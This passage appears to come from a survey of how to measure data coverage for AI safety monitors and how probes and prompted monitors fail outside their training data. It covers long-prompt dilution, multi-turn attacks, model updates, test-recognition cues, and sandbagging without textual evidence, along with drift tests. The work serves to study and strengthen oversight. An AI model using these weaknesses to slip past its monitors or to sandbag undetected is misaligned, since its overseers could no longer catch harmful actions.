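Here *P*(*x*) is the target share of cases in bin *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the actual share in the data. The divergence is zero if the two match, and it grows when data are scarce in bins with a large target share. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the team gives each empty bin a share of one in a million. On the team's own scale, a value below 0.05 is excellent and 0.5 or more fails.

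They first tried the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance mentions. With so many rows, the test rejected the match even for time to closest approach, whose distribution is almost exactly the intended one, with a divergence of only 0.0002. The altitude difference had data in about 90% of its bins but a divergence of 1.04, because most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero while the target extended to 2,800 feet on either side. But the target was an expert's assumption, and the paper acknowledges that realistic encounters tend to have small altitude differences. A failing score can therefore mean that the target is wrong.

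The paper also reports Cramér's *V*, the square root of the ratio of the chi-squared statistic to the number of rows. The published values look too small. For the time to closest approach, *V* is 0.0013, which implies a chi-squared statistic of at most about 3 for 1.97 million rows. With 100 bins, the test rejects only when the statistic exceeds about 123, so it would not have rejected this variable.

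A single score for a whole distribution can look good even when a small bin has too little data. Suppose long transcripts make up 5% of deployment but only 1% of the data. The divergence is 0.04, which counts as excellent, even though long transcripts are five times rarer in the data than in deployment. If the data had no long transcripts, the divergence would be 0.49, just short of failing. The procedure would catch that case because it separately requires data in every bin.

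The procedure also checks each variable separately. If half of a dataset's sessions are long and half use a web browser, both shares may match those in deployment even though no long session in the data used a browser.

### Combinatorial coverage

Suppose developers describe every transcript by ten attributes, such as its length, its programming language and the tools the agent used, and each attribute has five possible values. There are 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 full combinations, and 1,000 transcripts can contain at most 0.01% of them. But there are only 45 pairs of attributes, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values. Combinatorial coverage is the share of such small combinations that occur in a dataset *D*:

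$$CC_t(D)=\frac{\text{number of }t\text{-way combinations in }D}{\text{number of possible }t\text{-way combinations}}$$

Setting *t* = 2 counts pairs, and *t* = 3 counts triples, of which there are 15,000 in this example.

*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) gives a small example with a dataset of four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl). Each animal is described by whether it has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. The dataset contains 10 of the 12 possible pairs of attribute values. The two missing pairs are a hairy animal that doesn't bear live young, such as a platypus, and an ocean animal that doesn't, such as a salmon.

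Combinatorial coverage comes from software testing. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) cites reports that most software faults come from interactions among two, three or four components. Testers need separate evidence that a neural network's errors follow the same pattern, because a network isn't assembled from components in this way.

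A few dozen well-chosen transcripts can contain all 1,125 pairs, because each transcript contains 45. But a few dozen transcripts are too few to show that the monitor's miss rate is low, even if it catches every one. They could also fail to reveal a failure that occurs only when three particular values appear together, because a dataset with every pair need not contain that triple.

A large random sample can miss rare combinations of values. If two values each occur independently in 1% of transcripts, they occur together in about one transcript in 10,000, so a random sample of 1,000 will probably miss the pair.

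Low scores can be misleading too, because some combinations may not exist. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that in CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, 53.9% of the pairs of a class and a visual concept have no training examples. Many of these pairs probably don't occur in nature, since most species never have a red beak, for example. As with the aircraft, engineers have to remove impossible combinations before the percentage is useful, and each removal assumes that the combination can't occur.

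### Combinations that are new in deployment

Developers can avoid listing every possible combination by comparing two datasets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for this, called set difference combinatorial coverage. For deployment data *T* and recorded data *S*, it is the share of combinations in *T* that never occur in *S*:

$$SDCC_t(T,S)=\frac{|T_t\setminus S_t|}{|T_t|}$$

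*T<sub>t</sub>* and *S<sub>t</sub>* are the sets of *t*-way combinations in the two datasets. The value is 0 if the record contains every combination seen in deployment and 1 if it contains none of them.

One of the first applications was a classifier that detects aircraft in satellite images of California. Lanus and Freeman report that a model trained on images of Southern California lost accuracy in Northern California, but a model trained in the north did not lose accuracy in the south. Dataset size would suggest the opposite, since *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* gives 21,151 training images for the southern model and 10,849 for the northern one. The researchers favor the explanation that the northern images contained more of the south's pairs than the southern images did of the north's, by 10%. This is a single comparison between two regions, which may also differ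 in other ways.

In a more controlled test, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, 2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of several rotations. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether its shape has a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map that another network had learned from the upright images. They then separated the images whose pairs of attribute values all occurred in the training data from those with at least one new pair.

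| Rotation | Images with a new pair | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 81% | 96% |
| 30° | 375 | 51% | 76% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 18% | 49% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 9% | 21% |

Images with a new pair are clearly harder for the network, but at 30 degrees they account for only about 180 of some 2,500 errors. The other 93% were on images that the measure treats as covered. The measure also used the correct digit as one of its attributes, and a deployed system has no access to that.

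The measure did worse as a score for a whole dataset. The share of pairs in the rotated images that were absent from training rose only from 7% at 15 degrees of rotation to 9% at 90 degrees, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of training pairs absent from the rotated images rose from 4% to 28% and closely tracked the fall in accuracy. It can't explain the errors directly, because leaving familiar images out of a test doesn't make a network fail on the images that remain. Both this share and the errors probably reflect how far rotation moved the images on the learned map.

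Cody and Freeman used this opposite calculation on six other datasets, with three kinds of classifier. In nearly every case, the score differed between the inputs the classifier got right and those it got wrong, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset. Part of the difference may come from sample size alone, because a good classifier makes few errors, and a small group of inputs lacks many of the training pairs even if the inputs are typical.

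All these scores count a combination the same whether it occurs once or a thousand times. That is reasonable for ordinary software, which usually responds to the same input in the same way. But Lanus and Freeman point out that frequency matters for systems that learn statistically, and they list measures of it as future work.

### Neuron coverage and surprise

Software testers often report code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds some threshold for at least one test input. Later versions divided each neuron's output range into sections and counted how many the tests reached.

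Surprise measures compare a neural network's internal values for a new input with those for its training data. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes two kinds. One measures how likely the new values are given the training data, and the other measures their distance from the training values. Testers can check whether a test set includes inputs with many levels of surprise.

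Neuron coverage is often too easy to achieve. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested it on several language models. At a threshold of 0.5, 5,000 ordinary texts activated 99.9% of the neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. A score this close to its maximum can't show what else the data lack.

High scores also don't reliably indicate that a test set finds more faults. In experiments with four datasets and five networks, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) found no correlation between the leading coverage criteria and the number of faults that sets of natural images revealed. The researchers grouped similar errors so that errors with one cause weren't counted as separate faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues,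 2022) confirmed an earlier finding that searching for inputs that raise neuron coverage is less effective than gradient-based methods, which use the network's derivatives to find changes that cause errors.

Earlier studies had reported better results, mostly with adversarial inputs, which are altered to make the network fail. To separate the effect of the failure from the effect of the alteration, Ren and colleagues added adversarial texts to one copy of a test set and texts with similar but harmless changes to another. The adversarial texts raised the coverage scores by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones did. The scores rose when new text was added, whether or not the model made a mistake on it.

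The scores were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 configurations they rose as the texts became more diverse, and in 30 of 33 they rose as the categories became more balanced. Developers could use them to compare two test sets, but simpler measures may do this better. The best measure in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' study was geometric diversity, which needs no access to the network under test. A separate network turns each image into a list of features, which form the rows of a matrix *V*, and the diversity is

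$$G=\det(VV^\top)$$

This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. It is zero when one image's features are a weighted sum of the others', just as a record fails the rank test for persistent excitation when its inputs repeat the same pattern. Unlike that test, it is not backed by a theorem about what the data determine. A varied set of short transcripts can score highly even if it contains no long ones.

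### Distances between texts

Attributes such as length and programming language describe only part of a transcript, so developers can also compare texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a whole text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Developers can measure the distance from each deployment text to the nearest text in their data and report the share with no neighbor within a chosen distance. This applies the idea of an epsilon-net to a sample of texts, with the chosen distance as epsilon. They can also cluster all the texts and compare the share of each dataset in each cluster.

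MAUVE, a score that uses clusters in this way, is close to 1 when two collections of text have similar distributions and close to 0 when they differ strongly. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) applied MAUVE to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They built 192 pairs of datasets that differed in time period, user group or location. They grouped users by start date and number of prompts sent.

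To measure the effect on performance, one study fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts and answers from one dataset. It compared each one with an otherwise identical model trained on data that matched the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which model in each pair gave the better answer.

| What differed | MAUVE score | Comparisons lost to the matching model | Comparisons won |
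|---|---|---|---|
| Time period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random splits of the same data scored 0.96, so all three differences were real. On average, the mismatched models gave the worse answer in 73% of the comparisons, but this figure does not measure how much worse their answers were. Because the study tested chat models rather than monitors, it also does not show how much a monitor's miss rate would rise.

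The MAUVE score did not predict which kind of shift would do the most harm. User groups differed least by this measure, but the models lost about twice as often across user groups as across time periods. This may partly be because both models in the comparisons over time trained on prompts from overlapping months. Near-copies could also have helped the matching models in the user-group comparisons, because heavy users often sent many prompts from the same template. Within the comparisons over time, though, longer gaps brought both lower MAUVE scores and more losses.

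The choice of measure also matters. Seegmiller and Preum also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. It barely distinguished the shifted data from random splits, perhaps because the models' original training had already covered so much text.

The main weakness of embeddings for a safety monitor is that they may not represent the detail that makes a transcript dangerous. The routine backup and the leak that differ by a single address would probably have similar embeddings, so a dataset full of backups would appear to cover the leak. When coverage is measured with clusters, the result also depends on how broadly the developers define the clusters, as it does with the scenario types in the Good-Turing estimate.

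### Legal and certification requirements

EASA's requirements come from a 2024 concept paper, which is non-binding guidance on what certification may require. Developers have to state their data requirements for every variable, show that the data follow the prescribed distribution, and confirm that the test data cover the whole operational domain. They are also expected to check pairs of variables. The paper's methods are labeled "anticipated means of compliance", and Stefani and colleagues note that it sets no numerical thresholds.

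The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, although its duties for high-risk systems take effect in stages. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data for these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the specific setting where people will use the system, and developers must identify gaps that would prevent compliance. The article does not specify a coverage measure or a minimum score. Writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the article would not normally apply to a coding agent's monitor.

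Carmakers follow international standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken, such as a camera that misreads an unusual scene. Under this standard, manufacturers are meant to look for dangerous scenarios they don't yet know about and test the known ones. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on AI in vehicles, including the data used to develop it.

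### Variables that nobody listed

The result of the digit experiment depended on choosing the right attributes. When Cody and colleagues left out the region on the learned map, the correlation between the coverage score and the network's errors disappeared. The remaining attributes, ink and closed loops, barely change when a digit is rotated. Someone who had listed only those attributes would have found nearly perfect coverage for images that the network mostly misread.

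Engineers can test whether an attribute matters before relying on it. Lanus and Freeman describe a method that removes one combination of attribute values from the training data, trains a new model and checks whether that model does worse on images with that combination. For a dataset of aircraft in satellite images, resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both false alarms and misses. Season affected only misses, and the camera's maximum angle affected neither. The method requires training many models and can test only attributes already recorded.

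Suppose the coding agent's developers have data covering all 1,125 pairs of values for their ten attributes, but every transcript comes from a test environment. If the agent can recognize tests, whether a session is real may affect its behavior more than any of the ten attributes. Adding this as an eleventh attribute with two values creates 100 new pairs, and the data contain the 50 that involve tests. The score falls only from 100% to 96%, even though the data contain no real sessions. Measuring the share of deployment sessions whose pairs all appear in the data would expose the problem, because every deployment session contains a pair that the data lack, so the share is zero.

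## How language-model monitors fail outside their data

A gap in the data matters only if the monitor does worse there. Researchers can check a particular gap by building a monitor on one kind of data and testing it, unchanged, on another. In such experiments, some monitors missed nearly every harmful prompt once the prompts became long, and others raised many more false alarms after the model they monitored was updated. But some monitors have worked well on texts quite unlike their training data.

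### How probes and prompted monitors work

A prompted monitor is a language model whose instructions describe the kinds of harm to look for. Developers can make it look for something new by rewriting the instructions, but running a second model on every request is expensive. If the monitor is as capable as the model it checks, it can double the cost.

A probe is cheaper because it reuses numbers that the monitored model has already computed. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. A linear probe takes the activations *x<sub>j</sub>* of each token *j* at one layer, multiplies them by learned weights *w*, and averages the results over all *n* tokens:

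$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Training adjusts a probe's weights so that harmful examples get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Developers can combine the two by using the probe for clear cases and a language model for uncertain ones. When the team sent 8% of prompts to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide.

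Researchers often compare monitors using AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a deployed monitor has a threshold, and its miss rate and false alarm rate can change a great deal while its AUROC barely changes.

### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their cyberattack probes only on short prompts. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make long attacks, they placed a short harmful request before, after or between large collections of code, bringing the prompt close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The table gives the results for several probes and two prompted monitors. The harmless conversations in the last column are about cybersecurity, so they resemble attacks.

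| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
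| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Maximum-score probe | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 82.14% | 9.84% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 0.2% | 14.75% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across tokens. Suppose the tokens of a harmful request score +2 on average, the tokens of ordinary code score −1, and the threshold is 0. A request of 100 tokens scores 2 by itself and 0.5 with 100 tokens of code. With more than 200 tokens of code, the score falls below the threshold. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the score is −0.9997, only 0.0003 above that of code alone. Lowering the threshold would not help, because scores would ordinarily vary far more than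 that from one piece of code to another.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, using learned token weights. The problem still occurs, but in longer prompts. Suppose each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a code token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the 100 harmful ones have 99% of the total weight, and the score is close to 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 100 have only 10% of the weight, and the score is −0.7.

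The maximum-score probe avoids dilution by using only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns. Harmless text can't lower that maximum, but it can raise it. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The version in the table caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

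The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. This makes a single stray token less likely to cause an alarm, and text outside a window can't affect that window's average. Trained without any long prompts, the probe missed 3.03% of long attacks. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts lowered the miss rate to 1.34%, but cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of the team's processors, so the system had to keep moving them in and out during training.

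Developers still need long data despite the rolling-window probe's success. The attention probes and the maximum-score probe all missed between 8% and 10% of short attacks, so developers could not have told from short prompts alone which design worked on long ones. Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe after comparing the designs on test data that included long prompts. Each of their long attacks was a complete request surrounded by unrelated code. The 3.03% figure may not apply to an agent that spreads a harmful project over a long session, because the session might not contain any run of ten tokens that looks suspicious.

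Prompted monitors have no fixed averaging rule, but length can affect them too. Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well on long attacks as on short ones, but the smaller Flash Lite missed more than half of the long ones. More capable models also miss dangerous actions more often when very long stretches of harmless activity surround them.

### Conversations that turn harmful gradually

The multi-turn attacks begin with innocent or ambiguous questions about security and become clearly malicious over several messages. The ordinary attention probe missed 35.91% of them. Training on long prompts reduced the miss rate only to 29.34%, and the rolling windows reduced it to 26.25%, so most of the misses remained even with the methods that fixed the problem with length.

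Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, and that scarcity may explain the probes' failure on them. The probes may also be unsuited to attacks whose intent is clear only from several messages together. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and more examples would help with the first problem but perhaps not with the second.

The moving-average probe keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and uses the highest value that average reaches. It missed only 5.41% of multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75.41% of the harmless conversations about security, so it mostly detected the topic.

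### Why a model update can put familiar prompts outside the data

A probe takes a model's activations as input, not the prompt. If developers update the model, the same prompt produces different activations, which may lie far from the probe's training data. Because the prompts haven't changed, their density ratio is 1 everywhere, but the density ratio for the activations may be undefined.

Suppose a layer produces two numbers per prompt. Before a model update, harmful prompts give (1, 0) and harmless ones give (−1, 0), so a probe that uses only the first number separates them perfectly. After the update, harmful prompts give (0, 1) and harmless ones give (0, −1). The layer's output still separates the two kinds of prompt, but the first number is now zero for both, so the old probe gives them the same score.

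In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often monitors fail after a model is updated. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that the model would refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes on the same held-out prompts. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample counted as one case, for a total of 2,520.

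Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases. The worst results came from fine-tuning a model that was already quantized. The AUROC ended below 0.70 in about one in seven cases after fine-tuning, but never after quantization alone.

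The damage also depended on what the probe was built to detect. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that detect refusals. Some of the fine-tuning trained the models to handle personal information differently, which probably changed the activations that the personal-information probes used.

Because the 2,520 cases come from two models and a handful of fine-tuning runs, they are far from independent. For example, the study tested most of the fine-tuning changes twice, once as a separate add-on and once merged into the model's weights, with nearly identical results. The range of 43% to 54% therefore describes these runs better than it predicts the effects of another developer's fine-tuning. The contrast with quantization is more reliable because it appeared in both models and didn't depend on the exact cutoff of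 0.05.

The updated activations still contained most of the information that the probes needed. In 42 cases, Duan trained new probes on these activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The old probes can also be repaired without new labels. The repair runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. Each new activation then passes through the map before it reaches the probe. In the two-number example, the map would rotate (0, 1) back to (1, 0).

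Duan tested this realignment on 216 cases, of which 105 needed no repair. It succeeded in all of the other 111. A repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised it above 0.70, which is a fairly low standard, but typical results were much better. For personal information, the original AUROC was 0.855 and the best realigned values were between 0.853 and 0.861.

Smaller rotations may need no repair. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examined models further trained on another model's outputs. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 30 to 35 degrees, yet the old probes' AUROC changed by at most about 0.01. In the two-number example, a 30-degree turn would leave the first number with the correct sign and 87% of its original size.

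### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

A monitor can stop working even if its AUROC stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the highest 1%. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 15% of harmless prompts. The AUROC doesn't change, because the harmful prompts' scores rose by the same amount.

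Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found changes of this size in public models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold for a false alarm rate of 1%, and kept the probes and thresholds unchanged when they replaced the model with its successor. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had become unreliable.

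A threshold can also become too permissive. When Mistral replaced one version of its 7-billion-parameter chat model with the next, the old probe went from catching 73.8% of harmful prompts to catching 36.5%. Its AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, so developers who tracked only that figure would have missed the drop in detection.

Eight of the ten doublings involved training a raw base model to follow instructions, which is a bigger change than most deployed monitors would face. But smaller updates can matter too. In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned a base model for just 25 steps. Training on general instructions raised the false alarm rate to 1.6 times its target at the worst layer, while training on a safety dataset raised it to 21 times the target. Safety training like this could make a monitor useless if the false alarms lead operators to ignore it.

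Realignment is less reliable by this standard. Shire and Kim applied it to 27 updates without changing the thresholds. With a flexible map, the AUROC held up, but the false alarm rate was off its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27. With a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations, the rate was off by that much in 13.

Resetting the threshold was simpler and worked better. The developers need only run stored harmless prompts through the new model and find the score that 1% of them exceed. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, this brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. The method requires no new labels, but it assumes that the stored prompts still resemble the harmless ones in deployment. It also does not measure how many harmful prompts the probe misses, which requires labelled harmful prompts. For the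 worst of the 18 probes, the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after it with the new threshold.

A certificate for a probe therefore applies to one version of one model. If the probe examines only users' requests, developers can renew the certificate by running the old labelled requests through the new version. A coding agent's transcripts are harder to reuse, because the updated agent would act differently. Running the old transcripts through the new model would show how the probe scores the previous agent's behavior, not the new agent's.

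### Cues that accompany the danger

Suppose every harmful transcript in a training set comes from a staged test and every harmless one comes from a real user. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that probes can tell evaluation prompts from users' prompts, so a probe could classify every training example correctly, and every held-out example from the same sources, just by recognizing tests. In deployment it would miss harmful sessions, because none of them would be tests. The training data fit both "flag harm" and "flag tests", just as the record of the tank at rest fit both a stable and an unstable tank.

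In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings of honest and deceptive answers to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The classifier caught 89% of the sandbagging when the evaluation data mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model. It had learned to recognize which model wrote an answer, and could even separate one model's honest answers from another's.

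A monitor can also rely on a cue that is real evidence of the behavior but is missing when it matters most. Researchers often produce sandbagging by instructing a model to do badly, so the transcript contains the instruction and sometimes the model's written plan to follow it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Removing the tokens that revealed the behavior reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

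The same work then trained models to show the behavior without ever mentioning it. For bias, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.74 on the unfiltered transcripts to 0.58. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, barely better than chance. A prompted monitor could have found an explicit instruction to sandbag by reading it. The main reason to use a probe instead is to catch a model that hides its intentions, and these probes were close to useless for that.

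### Probes that transferred to new data

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports much better results outside the training data. The probes detect conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training texts, most of them between 20 and 200 words long. The researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, including doctors' notes, doctor-patient conversations, and prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Some test inputs were as long as 4,000 tokens. The probes' mean AUROC was 0.916, similar to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors.

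Part of the difference from the sandbagging probes comes from what the probes had to detect. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on what it is about, so the text contains the evidence even when new examples look different from the old ones. But a model that sandbags without mentioning it can produce the same text as a model that doesn't know the answer, in which case the text has no evidence of sandbagging.

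McKenzie and colleagues also tried to keep misleading cues out of their training data. GPT-4o wrote pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes texts, meant to be as similar as possible, in four languages and several tones, lengths and styles. The researchers then used a simple classifier based on word counts to find and remove examples whose stakes could be guessed from a few words. A monitor could then no longer use length or tone to predict the stakes, whereas in Lin and colleagues' data it could use the model's identity to predict deception.

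The probe still relied on some misleading cues. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious.

Where the evidence appears in a text also affects which probe design works best. Averaging over all tokens worked well for high-stakes conversations, where the whole text often contributes to the verdict, and probes that used only the highest score were generally less reliable. For harmful requests buried in code, probes that used the highest score did better than those that averaged. Developers can't choose between these designs without knowing where the evidence will appear in deployment. The high-stakes tests also involved a smaller increase in length. Their longest inputs were perhaps 15 times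 as long as the longest training texts, while the long attacks on Gemini were about 100 times as long as the longest short ones.

The tests were probably easier than deployment would be. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers removed examples whose stakes it labelled unclear, although a deployed probe would have to score such cases too. They checked some of the remaining labels by hand and found good agreement. The average also hides a failure on a dataset of posts about mental health, where the probes did worse than nearly all the language models. McKenzie and colleagues do not know why. A developer could not have predicted from the training data that this dataset, out of the six, would be the difficult one.

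Other attempts to move probes between datasets have been less successful. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for ordinary probes trained on one collection of math problems and tested on another, with the same underlying model. The paper's alternative method, which describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, raised the AUROC to 0.75. On two collections of toxic and unsafe conversations, this method did no better than ordinary probes on average.

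### From a high AUROC to a usable alarm

An AUROC of 0.916 also does not determine how many cases a monitor catches at an acceptable false alarm rate. At a 1% false alarm rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. They therefore recommend using the probe as a first filter, with a much higher false alarm rate, and checking the cases it flags with a monitor that uses more compute.

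*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) used the same high-stakes data to test a monitor that combined a probe with a word-based classifier. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of high-stakes cases with a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, and 74% with one meant to keep them below 10%. Part of the reason is that the calibration set had only 69 independent harmless examples, so the thresholds had to be very strict to guarantee those limits with 95% confidence. The actual false alarm rates were 0.7% and 2.3%. With more harmless examples, the thresholds could have been lower and the monitor would have caught more high-stakes cases.

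In another experiment, Gao used a probe to predict whether an agent would obey an attacker's instructions hidden in the documents and messages it read. The agent tried each task ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole task. One version of the probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of ten independent attempts raises at least one about 40% of the time, so a 5% limit per task required a much stricter threshold than a 5% limit per attempt would.

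The thresholds in that experiment also failed to carry over when only the users' tasks changed and the agent, probe and type of attack stayed the same. For the main probe, 100 harmless calibration cases supported an upper limit of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate, with 95% confidence. On the test tasks, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the test tasks had come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, the probability of a false-alarm rate at least this high would have been about 0.2%.

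## Detecting that deployment has left the data

Gao's limit on false alarms failed when users brought new tasks, and a developer would have learned this only by checking the alarms by hand. Developers can look for such changes while a monitor is running by testing whether recent cases still resemble the calibration data. Many of these tests need no labels, so they can run on all traffic but can't show whether the monitor's verdicts are still right.

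### Comparing recent cases with a reference

The simplest test uses the monitor's own scores. The developers store the scores of, say, 500 transcripts from normal operation and keep a window of the latest 100 scores. For every possible score *x*, they compute the share of scores at or below *x*, once for the window and once for the reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

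$$D=\max_x\big|F_{\text{window}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\big|$$

If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.3.

Developers still have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran the test on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest *D* in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima. No theorem limits the false alarm rate of this procedure. It is a measured rate that applies only to similar traffic over a similar length of time.

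A shift can also change the transcripts without changing the distribution of their scores. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares embeddings. It uses a similarity *k*, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 as they move apart:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k}_{\text{within window}}+\overline{k}_{\text{within reference}}-2\,\overline{k}_{\text{between}}$$

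If nothing has changed, recent transcripts resemble the reference transcripts as much as they resemble one another, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets is close to zero. To find out how large the MMD can get by chance, the developers repeatedly split the reference embeddings into two random groups and compute the MMD between them. A threshold that only 5% of these splits exceed gives a false alarm rate of about 5% for a single check.

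### Tests that developers can check at any time

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single check, so repeated checks make a false alarm much more likely. Over 100 independent checks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. Betting tests solve this problem. They start with one unit of imaginary money and, on each new case, bet part of it that something has changed.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe a betting test known as a conformal test martingale. For each new case, it computes a p-value *p*, the share of all cases so far, including the new one, whose scores are at least as high (with ties broken at random). If the cases are exchangeable, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier p-values were. The test then multiplies its wealth by

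$$h(p)=1+\epsilon\,(p-0.5)$$

where *ε* is −1, 0 or 1 and depends only on earlier p-values. The average of *h* over all values of *p* is 1, so no betting strategy can expect to make money unless the data have changed.

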